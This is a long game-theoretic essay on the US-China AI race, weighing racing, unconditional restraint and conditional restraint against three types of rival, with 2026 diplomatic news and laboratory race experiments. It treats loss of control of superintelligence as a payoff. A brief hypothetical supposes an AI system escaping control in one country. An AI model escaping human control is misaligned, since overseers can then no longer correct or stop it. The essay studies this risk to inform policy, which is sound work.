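People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma often leave the danger of losing control out of the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, scores each side by its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. On that measure, a country that pauses alone always falls behind, and loss of control doesn't lower its score. The paper leaves out loss of control on the grounds that it lies in the future, while defeat by a rival is an immediate danger. Some governments may well think this way. A president who believes that r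 is close to zero will act as if he were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the true risk is 20%.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that an AI this powerful would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of, and that its developers would probably have to improve it too fast for control methods to keep up. If they are right, an analyst shouldn't combine a W close to 1 with a low r, because the assumption that raises W also raises r. They also expect a race to increase the risk of war between great powers, and of a small group seizing power in the winning country. Adding these dangers to the payoffs would turn the game into a stag hunt at a lower r.

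Katzke and Futerman also show how a country that would prefer mutual restraint can end up racing. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, they will build it. They would hold back if they were confident that China would stop.

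*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, responds to the commentator Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence can't work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The post uses a small model in which nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, and a side that builds alone is certain to get it first. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of doom passes 1 / (1 + k). This threshold is Ash's 50% only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

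When doom is twice as bad, the post's boundary is 33%, compared with 10% in the calculations above, mainly because restraint has a different meaning in each model. In the post, countries that hold back never get superintelligence, so each gives up the prize. In Roussel and colleagues' model, they get it later and safely, so they have less to gain by racing. A permanent ban therefore requires a higher risk of doom to justify it than a delay does.

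The post quotes a different objection from Aschenbrenner, who thinks any arms control agreement would be unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy. In a stag hunt, a country gains nothing by breaking an agreement that its rival is keeping. But it may break the agreement out of fear that its rival is about to, so the objection still applies if neither side can check on the other.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether the term "arms race" fits. She writes that the developers are plainly going fast, but it isn't clear that going fast serves even their own selfish interests.

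### When the rival is already racing

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe cannot stop a race once it has begun. If a country's rival will carry on regardless, the country faces disaster whether it races or waits, so the disaster cancels out when it compares the two options. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which states rationally deploy AI even though the expected value is negative. Tan says RAND's model describes an earlier stage, when countries can still choose whether to start.

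The two models are closer than this suggests, because accelerating is also the best reply to an accelerating rival in RAND's model. In Roussel and colleagues' formula, the cost cancels only partly, but there is still a small suicide region. At r = 25%, each country gets −0.05 if both race, while a country that holds back alone gets −0.08. Tan's argument is strong if nothing a country does can change its rival's course, but weaker if each side can see whether the other has stopped, because mutual restraint is then possible again and the cost of catastrophe is a reason to choose it.

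The 28.6% boundary has much less support than the 10% one. RAND's model has no such boundary, and in the blog post's model restraint is the best reply to a racer only if doom is certain. The 28.6% figure also depends on keeping the racer's chance of winning at 80% for every value of r. In Roussel and colleagues' own function, a country that takes more risk also goes faster. With σ at 0.1, a racer beats a restrained rival 62% of the time at r = 5% and 95% of the time at r = 30%. If the odds vary this way, the lower boundary falls to about 6% and the upper one disappears, except when disaster is almost certain. A country that holds back against such a fast rival has little chance of winning, so its restraint does little to prevent disaster.

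Whether to fix the odds depends on what the government is unsure about. If it is deciding how many precautions to skip, it should expect more risk to bring more speed. If it knows roughly how fast a race would be but not how dangerous, it should hold the odds fixed and vary r alone, as the tables above do. Supporters and opponents of racing disagree about how dangerous a race would be.

### How much trust restraint requires

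At the baseline risk of 15%, neither choice is better against every rival. Holding back leaves a country 0.12 better off than racing if its rival also holds back, and 0.114 worse off if its rival races. Someone who trusted their own estimate of the rival could compare expected payoffs, which are higher for holding back if the chance that the rival holds back is above 0.114 / (0.12 + 0.114), or 49%.

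As r rises from 12% to 20%, the confidence a country needs that its rival will hold back falls from 74% to 23%. Two ministers who agree about the rival could still disagree about whether to race if their estimates of the risk differ by a few points.

Trust has a similar role in an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where it means a firm's belief that its rival is rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, but when it is intermediate, stopping at once is also an equilibrium.

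The 49% figure applies only to a rival whose choice is already fixed. If the rival responds to what the country does, the country has to judge the rival's type instead.

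## Choosing the columns: three types of rival

Each column of the table is a rival the government might face. Using the payoffs from the last section to choose these rivals is less arbitrary than listing plausible ones. The rival is in the same race, and its own calculation depends heavily on how likely it thinks a winner that raced is to lose control. Changing only this belief and keeping everything else at the baseline produces a cooperative rival, an opportunistic one and a determined racer.

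The rival's belief doesn't have to be correct. A government filling in the table uses its own estimate of r, here 15%, to value each outcome. It uses the rival's estimate only to predict what the rival will do. The calculations in this section are new and use the same illustrative numbers as before.

### Three types from one belief

Suppose two countries have agreed to hold back, and each will race if it catches the other racing. A rival gets 0.60 if it keeps the agreement and 0.84 − 2.4r if it cheats unnoticed, because it is then racing alone.

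If the other country notices, it starts racing too, but the cheater keeps a head start. With a late-start penalty of 0.1, the cheater wins 60% of the time instead of 50%. Both countries are now racing, so the winner loses control with probability r whichever it is. The cheater's payoff is:

0.6 × (1 − r) + 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − r) − 2r = 0.68(1 − r) − 2r

Undetected cheating beats restraint if r is below 10%, as in the earlier comparison between racing alone and holding back. Detected cheating beats restraint if 0.68 − 2.68r is more than 0.60, which happens when r is below 3.0%. These two thresholds separate the three types of rival.

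| Rival's estimate of r | Type | What it does under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | Cooperative | Holds back even if it could cheat unseen |
| 3.0% to 10% | Opportunistic | Cheats if it expects to get away with it |
| Below 3.0% | Determined racer | Cheats even if it expects to be caught |

All three types race if the other country races from the start, so a government that is already racing can't learn much about its rival's type from seeing it race too. (A rival that put r above 28.6% would give up instead of racing, but the table leaves out that case for now.)

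The next table gives the payoffs for one example of each type, as the rival itself would calculate them.

| Rival | Open race | Keeps the agreement | Cheats, detected | Cheats, undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (r = 15%) | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.278 | 0.48 |
| Opportunistic (r = 5%) | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.546 | 0.72 |
| Determined racer (r = 1%) | 0.574 | 0.60 | 0.653 | 0.816 |

In this model, determined racers exist only because cheating gives a head start. If a country could respond to cheating with no loss of time, a detected cheater would get 0.60 − 2.6r, which is below 0.60 for any risk above zero, so every rival certain of being caught would keep the agreement. With a late-start penalty of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the boundary for determined racers would rise from 3.0% to 5.8%.

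### How much detection an opportunist needs

An opportunist that puts r at 5% gets 0.60 by complying. If it cheats, it gets 0.546 when the other country detects it and 0.72 otherwise. With d for the probability of detection, cheating is worth:

0.546d + 0.72(1 − d) = 0.72 − 0.174d

This falls to 0.60 when d is 0.12 / 0.174, or 0.69. The opportunist therefore complies if it thinks the other country has more than a 69% chance of catching it early enough to respond.

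The threshold varies a great deal within the opportunistic range:

| Rival's estimate of r | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0.84 |
| 5% | 0.69 |
| 6% | 0.54 |
| 8% | 0.26 |
| 9% | 0.13 |

A rival at 9% would comply under quite weak monitoring, while one at 4% would comply only if inspectors rarely missed anything. Putting both in one column hides this difference, so an analyst should say which opportunist the column represents. The tables here use the opportunist at 5%.

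The rival acts on its own estimate of d, so monitoring deters it less when the monitoring is secret. An intelligence agency that could find 80% of hidden training programmes would not deter this opportunist if it thought the figure was 50%. Detection also deters only if a response follows. Against a country that holds back whatever happens, the opportunist gets 0.72 from racing whether or not it is detected, so it races.

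### Disbelief and indifference

A rival might also race because it doesn't much mind the catastrophe. At C = 0, loss of control is worth 0 to it, only slightly less than the 0.2 it would get by losing a safe race. A leader who cared mainly about staying in power might reason this way.

For any C, detected cheating beats restraint when r is below 0.08 / (0.68 + C), and undetected cheating beats it when r is below 0.3 / (1 + C).

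| Cost of loss of control to the rival | Determined racer below | Opportunistic up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8% | 30% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 15% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 2.7% |

A rival with C = 0 that puts r at 10% and a rival with C = 2 that puts r at 1% are both determined racers. An observer could not tell them apart by their conduct alone. They can share a column because the table depends only on what the rival will do.

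If evidence from shared safety research convinced both rivals that r was 15%, the one that had not believed in the danger would become cooperative. The one that was indifferent to the danger would become an opportunist, and would comply only if it expected cheating to be detected more than 84.5% of the time.

### Trust and the security dilemma

Robert Jervis's "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) describes a similar problem in international politics, where many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis used the stag hunt to explain how two states that would both prefer restraint can then end up in an arms race. He thought the danger was greatest when attack has the advantage over defence and states can't tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

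AI may well meet both conditions. A large winner's advantage rewards whoever moves first, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a superintelligence, testing safety methods or answering customers' questions. A cooperative rival that misreads what it sees may start racing out of fear. It is most likely to do so near the 10% boundary. At r = 12%, as the last section showed, a country needs to be 74% confident that the other will hold back.

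Jervis pointed out in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that the right policy depends on the kind of adversary a state faces. Threats can restrain an aggressor but provoke a frightened state, while concessions can calm a frightened state but encourage an aggressor.

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) defines trust as the belief that the other side is trustworthy, meaning that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. At the baseline, a rival is trustworthy if it puts r above 10%. Kydd's untrustworthy states usually have different motives from trustworthy ones, such as a wish to expand, but here a rival can be untrustworthy just because it thinks AI is safe. There are two types of untrustworthy rival: those that monitoring can restrain, because they might be detected, and those that it can't.

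Kydd argued that a state can earn trust through costly signals, actions that an untrustworthy state would be reluctant to take. His main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for NATO to do the same. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to do that.

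Signing an AI agreement is a much weaker signal. In the payoff table above, an open race is the worst result for all three rivals, so each would rather sign than see both countries race from the start. Even the determined racer would sign knowing that inspectors would catch it cheating, because it gets 0.653 in that case and only 0.574 in an open race.

Gorbachev's cuts would have taken time to reverse, and a comparable step in AI would have to reduce the head start a cheater could gain. Dismantling data centres might do this, if rebuilding them took longer than the other country needed to respond. With no head start, the determined racer in the example would get 0.574 if detected, no better than in an open race. It would then comply if it thought the chance of detection was above 89%. Such a measure would restrain the racer without revealing what it believed about the risk.

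### Two laboratory races

Deriving types from beliefs assumes that players weigh risks and rewards roughly as the formula does. Two 2026 experiments offer some evidence on whether people and language models do so in a simple race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports on 338 people who played its game in pairs. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Unsafe choices raised the risk that the winner would lose everything. Someone who chose unsafe every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

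The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A separate test of each player's appetite for risk also did not predict who would play unsafe. In unplanned analyses, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's previous move. An unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round.

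The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, being further ahead made an unsafe choice less likely, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

The rules of the game may partly explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a player earns 1 point for a round in which both choose safe, and 2.4 for choosing unsafe against a safe opponent. Players who tie split the prize of 100 points. In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always choose safe get 59 points each.

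One unsafe choice against such an opponent is enough to win the whole prize. The risk of losing everything is proportional to the share of unsafe choices, so even in the 90% group that one choice carries only a 10% risk, and it raises the player's expected payoff from 59 to about 99. In the 60% group the risk is just under 7%, so players in both groups had nearly the same reason to make the unsafe choice.

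The researchers also built an evolutionary model, in which strategies that earn more become more common. With strong selection, the most successful strategy at a maximum risk of 10% was to always choose unsafe. At 60% it was to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% to start safe and then copy. This resembles the shift from determined racer to cooperative rival as the believed risk rises. But the model fitted the human data best when selection was very weak, which means the players' behaviour was much noisier than this pattern.

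Pham and colleagues gave language models the same game in seven versions and extended it to races with up to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they tested their understanding of the game with 41 questions about the rules, the payoffs and the current state of a race. Some models could recall the rules well but still lose track of who was ahead or miscalculate the expected payoff. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or relabelling the two actions could change its later choices, even though the rules were the same.

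The models had no common strategy. Two models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could respond quite differently to risk, to the opponent's last move and to their position in the race. Pham and colleagues describe the models' policies as extreme and human behaviour as more diverse. They limit their findings to the models, prompts and settings they tested. If an official asked a language model to play a rival government, its choices might therefore reflect the model used more than the rival's likely behaviour.

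Neither experiment can estimate how many governments belong in each column. Disagreement about risk separates the types here, but the experimenters announced the risk, so players could not disagree about it. Each player also saw the opponent's choice after every round, so neither could cheat secretly. And the setback hurt only the winner, whereas loss of control would hurt both countries.

The results from human players are another reason to be wary of treating types as fixed. If governments behave at all like these players, a rival's last move may predict its next one better than any estimate of its beliefs. But the players were individuals who made quick decisions alone with little at stake, while governments have advisers, intelligence agencies and months to think. The experiments are therefore better evidence that conditional behaviour is common than that any particular government will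 show it.

### How Washington and Beijing look to each other

The two governments' dealings in autumn 2026 give each some evidence about the other. China's commerce ministry said that a first dialogue on AI had taken place during the September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit later that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026".

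Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the U.S.-China AI safety channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

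Expectations for the November talks were fairly specific. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In China, Yuyuan Tantian's commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in their November AI dialogue?") suggested agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and proposed rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, so the commentary may reflect official thinking, but it was not a negotiating position.

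Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", his term for AI. On the same day Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

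Bessent reported the most concrete result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention this agreement.

It is unclear whether the separate round of talks due in November took place. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account describes one. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next round as set for November. Under the White House's wording, the Shenzhen meeting itself could count as the promised exchange.

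An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude from all this that the United States is a determined racer. Trump has said that the feared catastrophes won't happen, which suggests a very low estimate of r. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But, as in Jervis's security dilemma, a cooperative government might well do the same if it feared that China would race.

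It is no easier for Washington to tell which type of rival China is. Xi's remarks about human control fit a leader who takes the risk seriously, but they also fit one who wants the United States to slow down while China catches up, as Goldstein suspects. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own, and that it is probably many years behind. But any of the three types might want a domestic chip supply, since the United States could tighten its export controls at any time.

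The agreements so far don't help tell the types apart, because a racer gives up so little by signing them. A hotline, a dialogue and an exchange of testing methods would leave a secret programme intact, and a racer might learn something useful from them. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. A government could keep a human in charge of every military operation while building superintelligence as fast as it could.

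A working incident channel could change a rival's type even if it couldn't reveal it. Suppose a government puts r at 2%, then learns through the channel that a system in the other country escaped control, and raises its estimate to 5%. It would change from a determined racer to an opportunist, and monitoring that had been useless against it could begin to work. But the channel would work only if each government reported its own failures honestly, and a government that wanted to hide its programme's progress would have a strong reason not to.

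## Working the first table: racing, unconditional restraint and conditional restraint

The first table has nine cells, one for each pairing of three strategies with three types of rival. Entente comes later because it needs further assumptions about allies. The payoffs are new calculations from Roussel and colleagues' formula, with the same illustrative values as before. Conditional restraint also has a *verification cost*, v, which is the payoff lost to monitoring while a restraint agreement lasts. Here v is set at 0.02, a thirtieth of the value of mutual restraint.

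### The payoffs

| Strategy | Cooperative rival | Opportunistic rival | Determined racer | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Unconditional restraint | 0.60 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Conditional restraint | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Every type of rival responds to racing by racing, so the payoff is the same across the racing row, and a government that races gains nothing from having a friendly rival.

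If the government holds back unconditionally, a cooperative rival does the same and each gets 0.60. An opportunist races because detection would bring no response, and a determined racer also races. The government holds back alone against either of them and gets 0.096.

Under conditional restraint, a cooperative rival again holds back, and the government gets 0.58, which is 0.60 minus 0.02 for monitoring. The government also gets 0.58 against the opportunist, on the assumption that the opportunist expects a chance of detection above 69%, which is high enough to deter it.

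The determined racer races openly from the start. The agreement collapses before the government has paid for any monitoring, so v drops out, and the government joins the race late. With the late-start penalty of 0.1, it wins 40% of the time instead of 50%:

0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.34 + 0.102 − 0.30 = 0.142

Racing late is still better for the government than continuing to hold back, which would yield 0.096, so the rival has reason to believe the threat. But assuming that the rival races openly makes conditional restraint look better than it is. A determined racer would do better, by its own payoffs, to hide its programme, and if monitoring missed it, the government would be worse off than if the rival had raced openly.

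### The regrets

The best payoffs in the three columns are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.21. Each strategy is best against one type of rival, so none of them is dominated. Subtracting each payoff from the best one in its column gives the regrets:

| Strategy | Cooperative rival | Opportunistic rival | Determined racer | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Unconditional restraint | 0 | 0.484 | 0.114 | 0.484 |
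| Conditional restraint | 0.02 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

Racing has its maximum regret, 0.39, when the government starts a race with a rival that would have held back. The government has a 50% chance of finishing first whether or not it races, so all of the regret comes from a 15% risk of losing control that neither country needed to take.

Unconditional restraint has its highest regret, 0.484, against the opportunist. The government saves 0.02 by not monitoring, but the rival races when inspectors could have restrained it. The government's payoff against a determined racer is just as low, but its regret there is only 0.114 because no strategy does well against that rival.

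Conditional restraint has its highest regret when the government offers a deal to a rival that was always going to race. The risk of losing control is 15% whether the government starts early or late, so starting late only lowers its chance of winning, by ten percentage points. A safe win is worth 0.8 more than a safe loss, and the winner keeps control 85% of the time, so the regret is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.068.

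Minimax regret selects conditional restraint by a wide margin, since the next smallest maximum regret, 0.39, is nearly six times as large. Savage defended the rule on the grounds that he could lose at most a known and modest amount, and that defence works well here. His reading of the columns as people who disagree also works well. A minister certain that the rival will race gives up 0.068 by accepting conditional restraint, and one certain that the rival is cooperative gives up 0.02.

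### Why maximin picks racing

A government using maximin would race instead, because racing has the highest worst payoff, at 0.21, compared with 0.142 for conditional restraint and 0.096 for unconditional restraint.

In every row the worst payoff occurs against the determined racer, so maximin ranks the strategies by that column alone. Dominitz and Manski use the term "incredible certitude" for a strong belief without a credible foundation, such as an unsupported conviction that only one state of the world is possible. They warn that leaving out realistic states makes some actions look dominated when they are not. An official who was certain in this way that the rival is a determined racer would delete the other two columns, and racing would then dominate. An official who keeps all three columns but uses maximin also chooses racing.

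Racing's worst-case payoff is 0.068 higher than conditional restraint's, but its payoff is 0.37 lower against each of the other two types of rival. Racing also carries a 15% risk of losing control against every rival, while conditional restraint carries that risk only against the determined racer. Choosing by worst-case payoff, which has a reputation for caution, therefore selects the strategy most likely to end in loss of control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes how officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable to them.

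A government using maximin would still not choose conditional restraint if it considered loss of control much worse than C = 2. Against a determined racer, both racing and conditional restraint end in a race between two countries. Raising C lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so conditional restraint, which starts the race late, stays 0.068 behind.

Unconditional restraint, by contrast, reduces the risk against a racer from 15% to 12%. Roussel and colleagues give a formula for the "unilateral break" threshold, the cost of losing control, C, above which a country prefers to pause even if its rival races. At the baseline values, the threshold is 5.8. If the rivals' conduct stays the same, a government using maximin races when C is below 5.8 and chooses unconditional restraint when C is above it. It never chooses conditional restraint, even though that strategy does nearly as well as the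 best one against every type of rival at the baseline.

### The odds that would justify racing

Someone willing to put odds on the rival can compare expected payoffs. Conditional restraint pays 0.58 against both the cooperative rival and the opportunist, so the comparison with racing depends only on q, the probability of a determined racer:

0.58 × (1 − q) + 0.142 × q > 0.21, which holds when q < 0.37 / 0.438, or about 84%

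At even odds, conditional restraint is worth 0.361 and racing 0.21. Racing has the higher expected value only if the rival is more than about 84% likely to be a determined racer. In the earlier comparison, where the rival's choice was already fixed, a country needed to be 49% confident that its rival would hold back. Here it needs only about a 16% chance that the rival is one of the two types that a deal can restrain. The requirement is lower because racing now provokes a rival that would otherwise have held back, and because the government responds if the deal fails.

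Monitoring is also easy to justify. If the government has ruled out a determined racer, unconditional restraint is better than conditional restraint only when the rival is more than 96% likely to be cooperative. A 4% chance of an opportunist is therefore enough to offset the 0.02 lost to monitoring.

*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) argues that policymakers cannot avoid probabilities by declaring them unknowable, because every choice, including doing nothing, is an implicit bet. On this view, a government that rejects conditional restraint and races is betting that its rival is at least 84% likely to be a determined racer, and it should defend that figure. Dominitz and Manski would disagree that the choice reveals a belief, since they treat maximin as a reasonable rule for people who have no credible probabilities. The figure is useful in either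 case, because officials who could never agree on whether q is 30% or 60% can still agree that it is below 84%.

### The legal argument from maximin to precaution

Legal scholars have mostly discussed maximin as a reason for caution about AI. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of AI*, call AI "precisely the type of technology" that suits this kind of precautionary strategy. They don't think a large-scale calamity is likely, but they consider AI's benefits as uncertain as its dangers. Where nobody can weigh the two reliably, they want regulators to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

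They have several replies to people who fear that caution would mean losing AI's benefits. Regulation doesn't have to be a ban, and some of the benefits also bring harms, as when economic growth puts people out of work. Regulators could relax the rules in an emergency, such as an approaching asteroid that only a powerful AI could help deflect. People would also keep innovating without such AI, and later generations could still decide to speed up.

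The last of these replies is weaker when there is a rival, because a country that holds back may have fallen behind by the time it changes its mind. The late-start penalty in the table measures that loss.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, uses the argument against commentators who think governments should ignore catastrophic AI risks because nobody can quantify them. He replies that governments already act on risks they can only estimate, such as pandemics and climate change. He also defends the estimates, arguing that an expert can judge separately how likely it is that superhuman AI will arrive, that it will be misaligned, and that it will then destroy humanity, and multiply the three probabilities. But the more trustworthy such estimates are, the less we need a rule that doesn't use probabilities.

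*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related case under international law. It places AI in a category of risk that could, in theory, require precautionary regulation even though scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence at all. But a duty on every state would not settle what one state should do if another ignored it.

Cass Sunstein, a scholar of regulation, is more sceptical, and in *Maximin* (2020) he calls the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to reduce well-being. He finds it attractive under four conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. A 15% risk of losing control seems to meet that one. But Sunstein points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also favour eliminating such a danger. In the table, an expected-value calculation supports conditional restraint over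 a wide range of odds, while maximin opposes it.

Some scholars call deep uncertainty "Knightian", after the economist Frank Knight. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* treats maximin as a tempting response to it, and suggests that some problems raised by AI may involve it. Uncertainty about a rival's type may well be Knightian, but in this table maximin leads to racing.

### When the rival is the worst case

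The legal argument works when the uncertainty is about the technology. Suppose the rival is certain to hold back, and the government can't tell whether r is 1% or 25%. Racing scores 0.816 at 1% and 0.24 at 25%, while restraint scores 0.60 at both, so maximin selects restraint. If the rival is certain to race, racing is better at both levels of risk, with 0.574 against 0.342 at 1% and −0.05 against −0.08 at 25%. Maximin can therefore recommend either restraint or racing, depending on whether the worst case concerns the technology or the rival.

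Some American officials see the rival as the worst case. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, wrote in its AI strategy memorandum (2026) that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told his staff to treat risk trade-offs as if the country were at war, and to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of public release. The memorandum is about military use of AI, not a race to superintelligence, and it doesn't estimate either risk. Vice President JD Vance has raised the possibility that Americans who paused for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as Arbel and Tokson report in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026).

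One team in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* made a fuller argument of the same kind. It called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk and concluded that the United States could not safely slow down while waiting for proper legislation. Governments have aimed precaution at adversaries before. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, Vermeule's examples of precautionary principles include safety tests for drugs and nuclear plants, as well as the Bush administration's "one percent" doctrine, under which even a minuscule risk of terrorism justified countermeasures.

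*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two presidential directives from June 2026 that add to the American position set out in Hegseth's memorandum. One set up voluntary government reviews of the most advanced models before release, and the other required rigorous testing of AI used for national security while still calling for faster adoption. Better testing might lower r, but neither directive makes American conduct depend on what China does, so a government that took only these steps would still belong in the racing row.

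Arbel and Tokson, two of the scholars who recommended maximin in 2024, reply that officials exaggerate what a country loses by coming second. They argue that AI has no finish line and that its methods spread quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own four months later. They concede that leads in chipmaking equipment have lasted for decades. They also concede that self-improving AI might give its owner a lasting advantage if its progress were exponential, but they doubt it would be.

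In the table's terms, they are arguing for a lower W. If W were below about 0.35 and nothing else changed, holding back would have a higher payoff than racing even against a determined racer, and maximin would select unconditional restraint. Their argument for caution therefore depends on how much a lead is worth as well as how dangerous AI is.

Phillips-Robins objects more generally that maximin gives no guidance when every option could lead to the worst outcome. Loss of control, scored at −2, is possible under all three strategies, so maximin applied to final outcomes would rank them equally. The table avoids this problem by averaging over chance within each cell, as Savage recommended.

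John Rawls, who made maximin famous among philosophers with *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it suited only some uncertain choices, those in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst results of the alternatives. A government unsure of its rival may meet the first condition. But racing guarantees only 0.21, while conditional restraint could bring 0.58 and at worst brings 0.142. For Rawls's reasoning to support racing, the government would have to care very little about the difference between 0.21 and 0.58, or a great deal about the difference between 0.21 and 0.142.

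## How the verdict depends on the risk of losing control

The first table set r, the risk of losing control, at 15%, and changing r can reverse the verdict. The calculations below change only the government's own estimate of r and keep the behavior of each type of rival the same. A real discovery about the danger might also change the rival's estimate, and with it the rival's type.

### Maximum regret from 1% to 50%

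The table gives each strategy's maximum regret. As in the earlier tables, its values are newly calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formula, using illustrative numbers.

| Loss-of-control risk | Racing | Unconditional restraint | Conditional restraint | Minimax regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.026 | 0.24 | 0.079 | Racing |
| 3% | 0.078 | 0.27 | 0.078 | Almost a tie |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.076 | Conditional restraint |
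| 15% | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.068 | Conditional restraint |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.068 | Conditional restraint |
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.22 | Conditional restraint |

Racing always has its largest regret against a cooperative rival. That regret is 2.6r, so each extra percentage point of risk adds 0.026. Conditional restraint has its largest regret against a determined racer. As r rises, this regret falls slowly at first, because a head start is worth less when the winner often loses control. It rises again once r passes 28.6%, because above that level the best reply to a racer is to hold back, and joining the race late only adds to the danger.

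The figures for 30% and 50% depend on the government's threat to start racing if it catches its rival doing so, which it might not carry out. At that point it gets 0.52 − 2.52r by starting late and 0.36 − 1.76r by continuing to hold back, so starting late is better only if r is below about 21%. Above that level, a government acting in its own interest would not respond to cheating by racing, and an opportunist who knew this would cheat. Conditional restraint would then amount to unconditional restraint, except that the government would also pay for inspections. Racing would still do badly. At r = 25%, with the opportunist no longer deterred, racing has a maximum regret of 0.65, compared with 0.03 for unconditional restraint.

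### The switching point

The exact level of risk at which the choice changes comes from comparing two regrets. Against a cooperative rival, mutual restraint pays 1 − W/2. Racing keeps that amount only if the winner keeps control, and costs C if the winner doesn't, so its regret is:

r × (1 − W/2 + C)

Against a determined racer, conditional restraint gives up some of its chance of winning. With λ for the late-start penalty, its regret is:

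W × λ × (1 − r)

The two are equal when r is:

r* = Wλ / (1 − W/2 + C + Wλ) = 0.08 / (0.6 + 2 + 0.08) = 0.08 / 2.68 = 3.0%

Minimax regret selects racing when the risk of losing control is below r* and conditional restraint when it is above r*. A higher C lowers r*, while a higher W or λ raises it.

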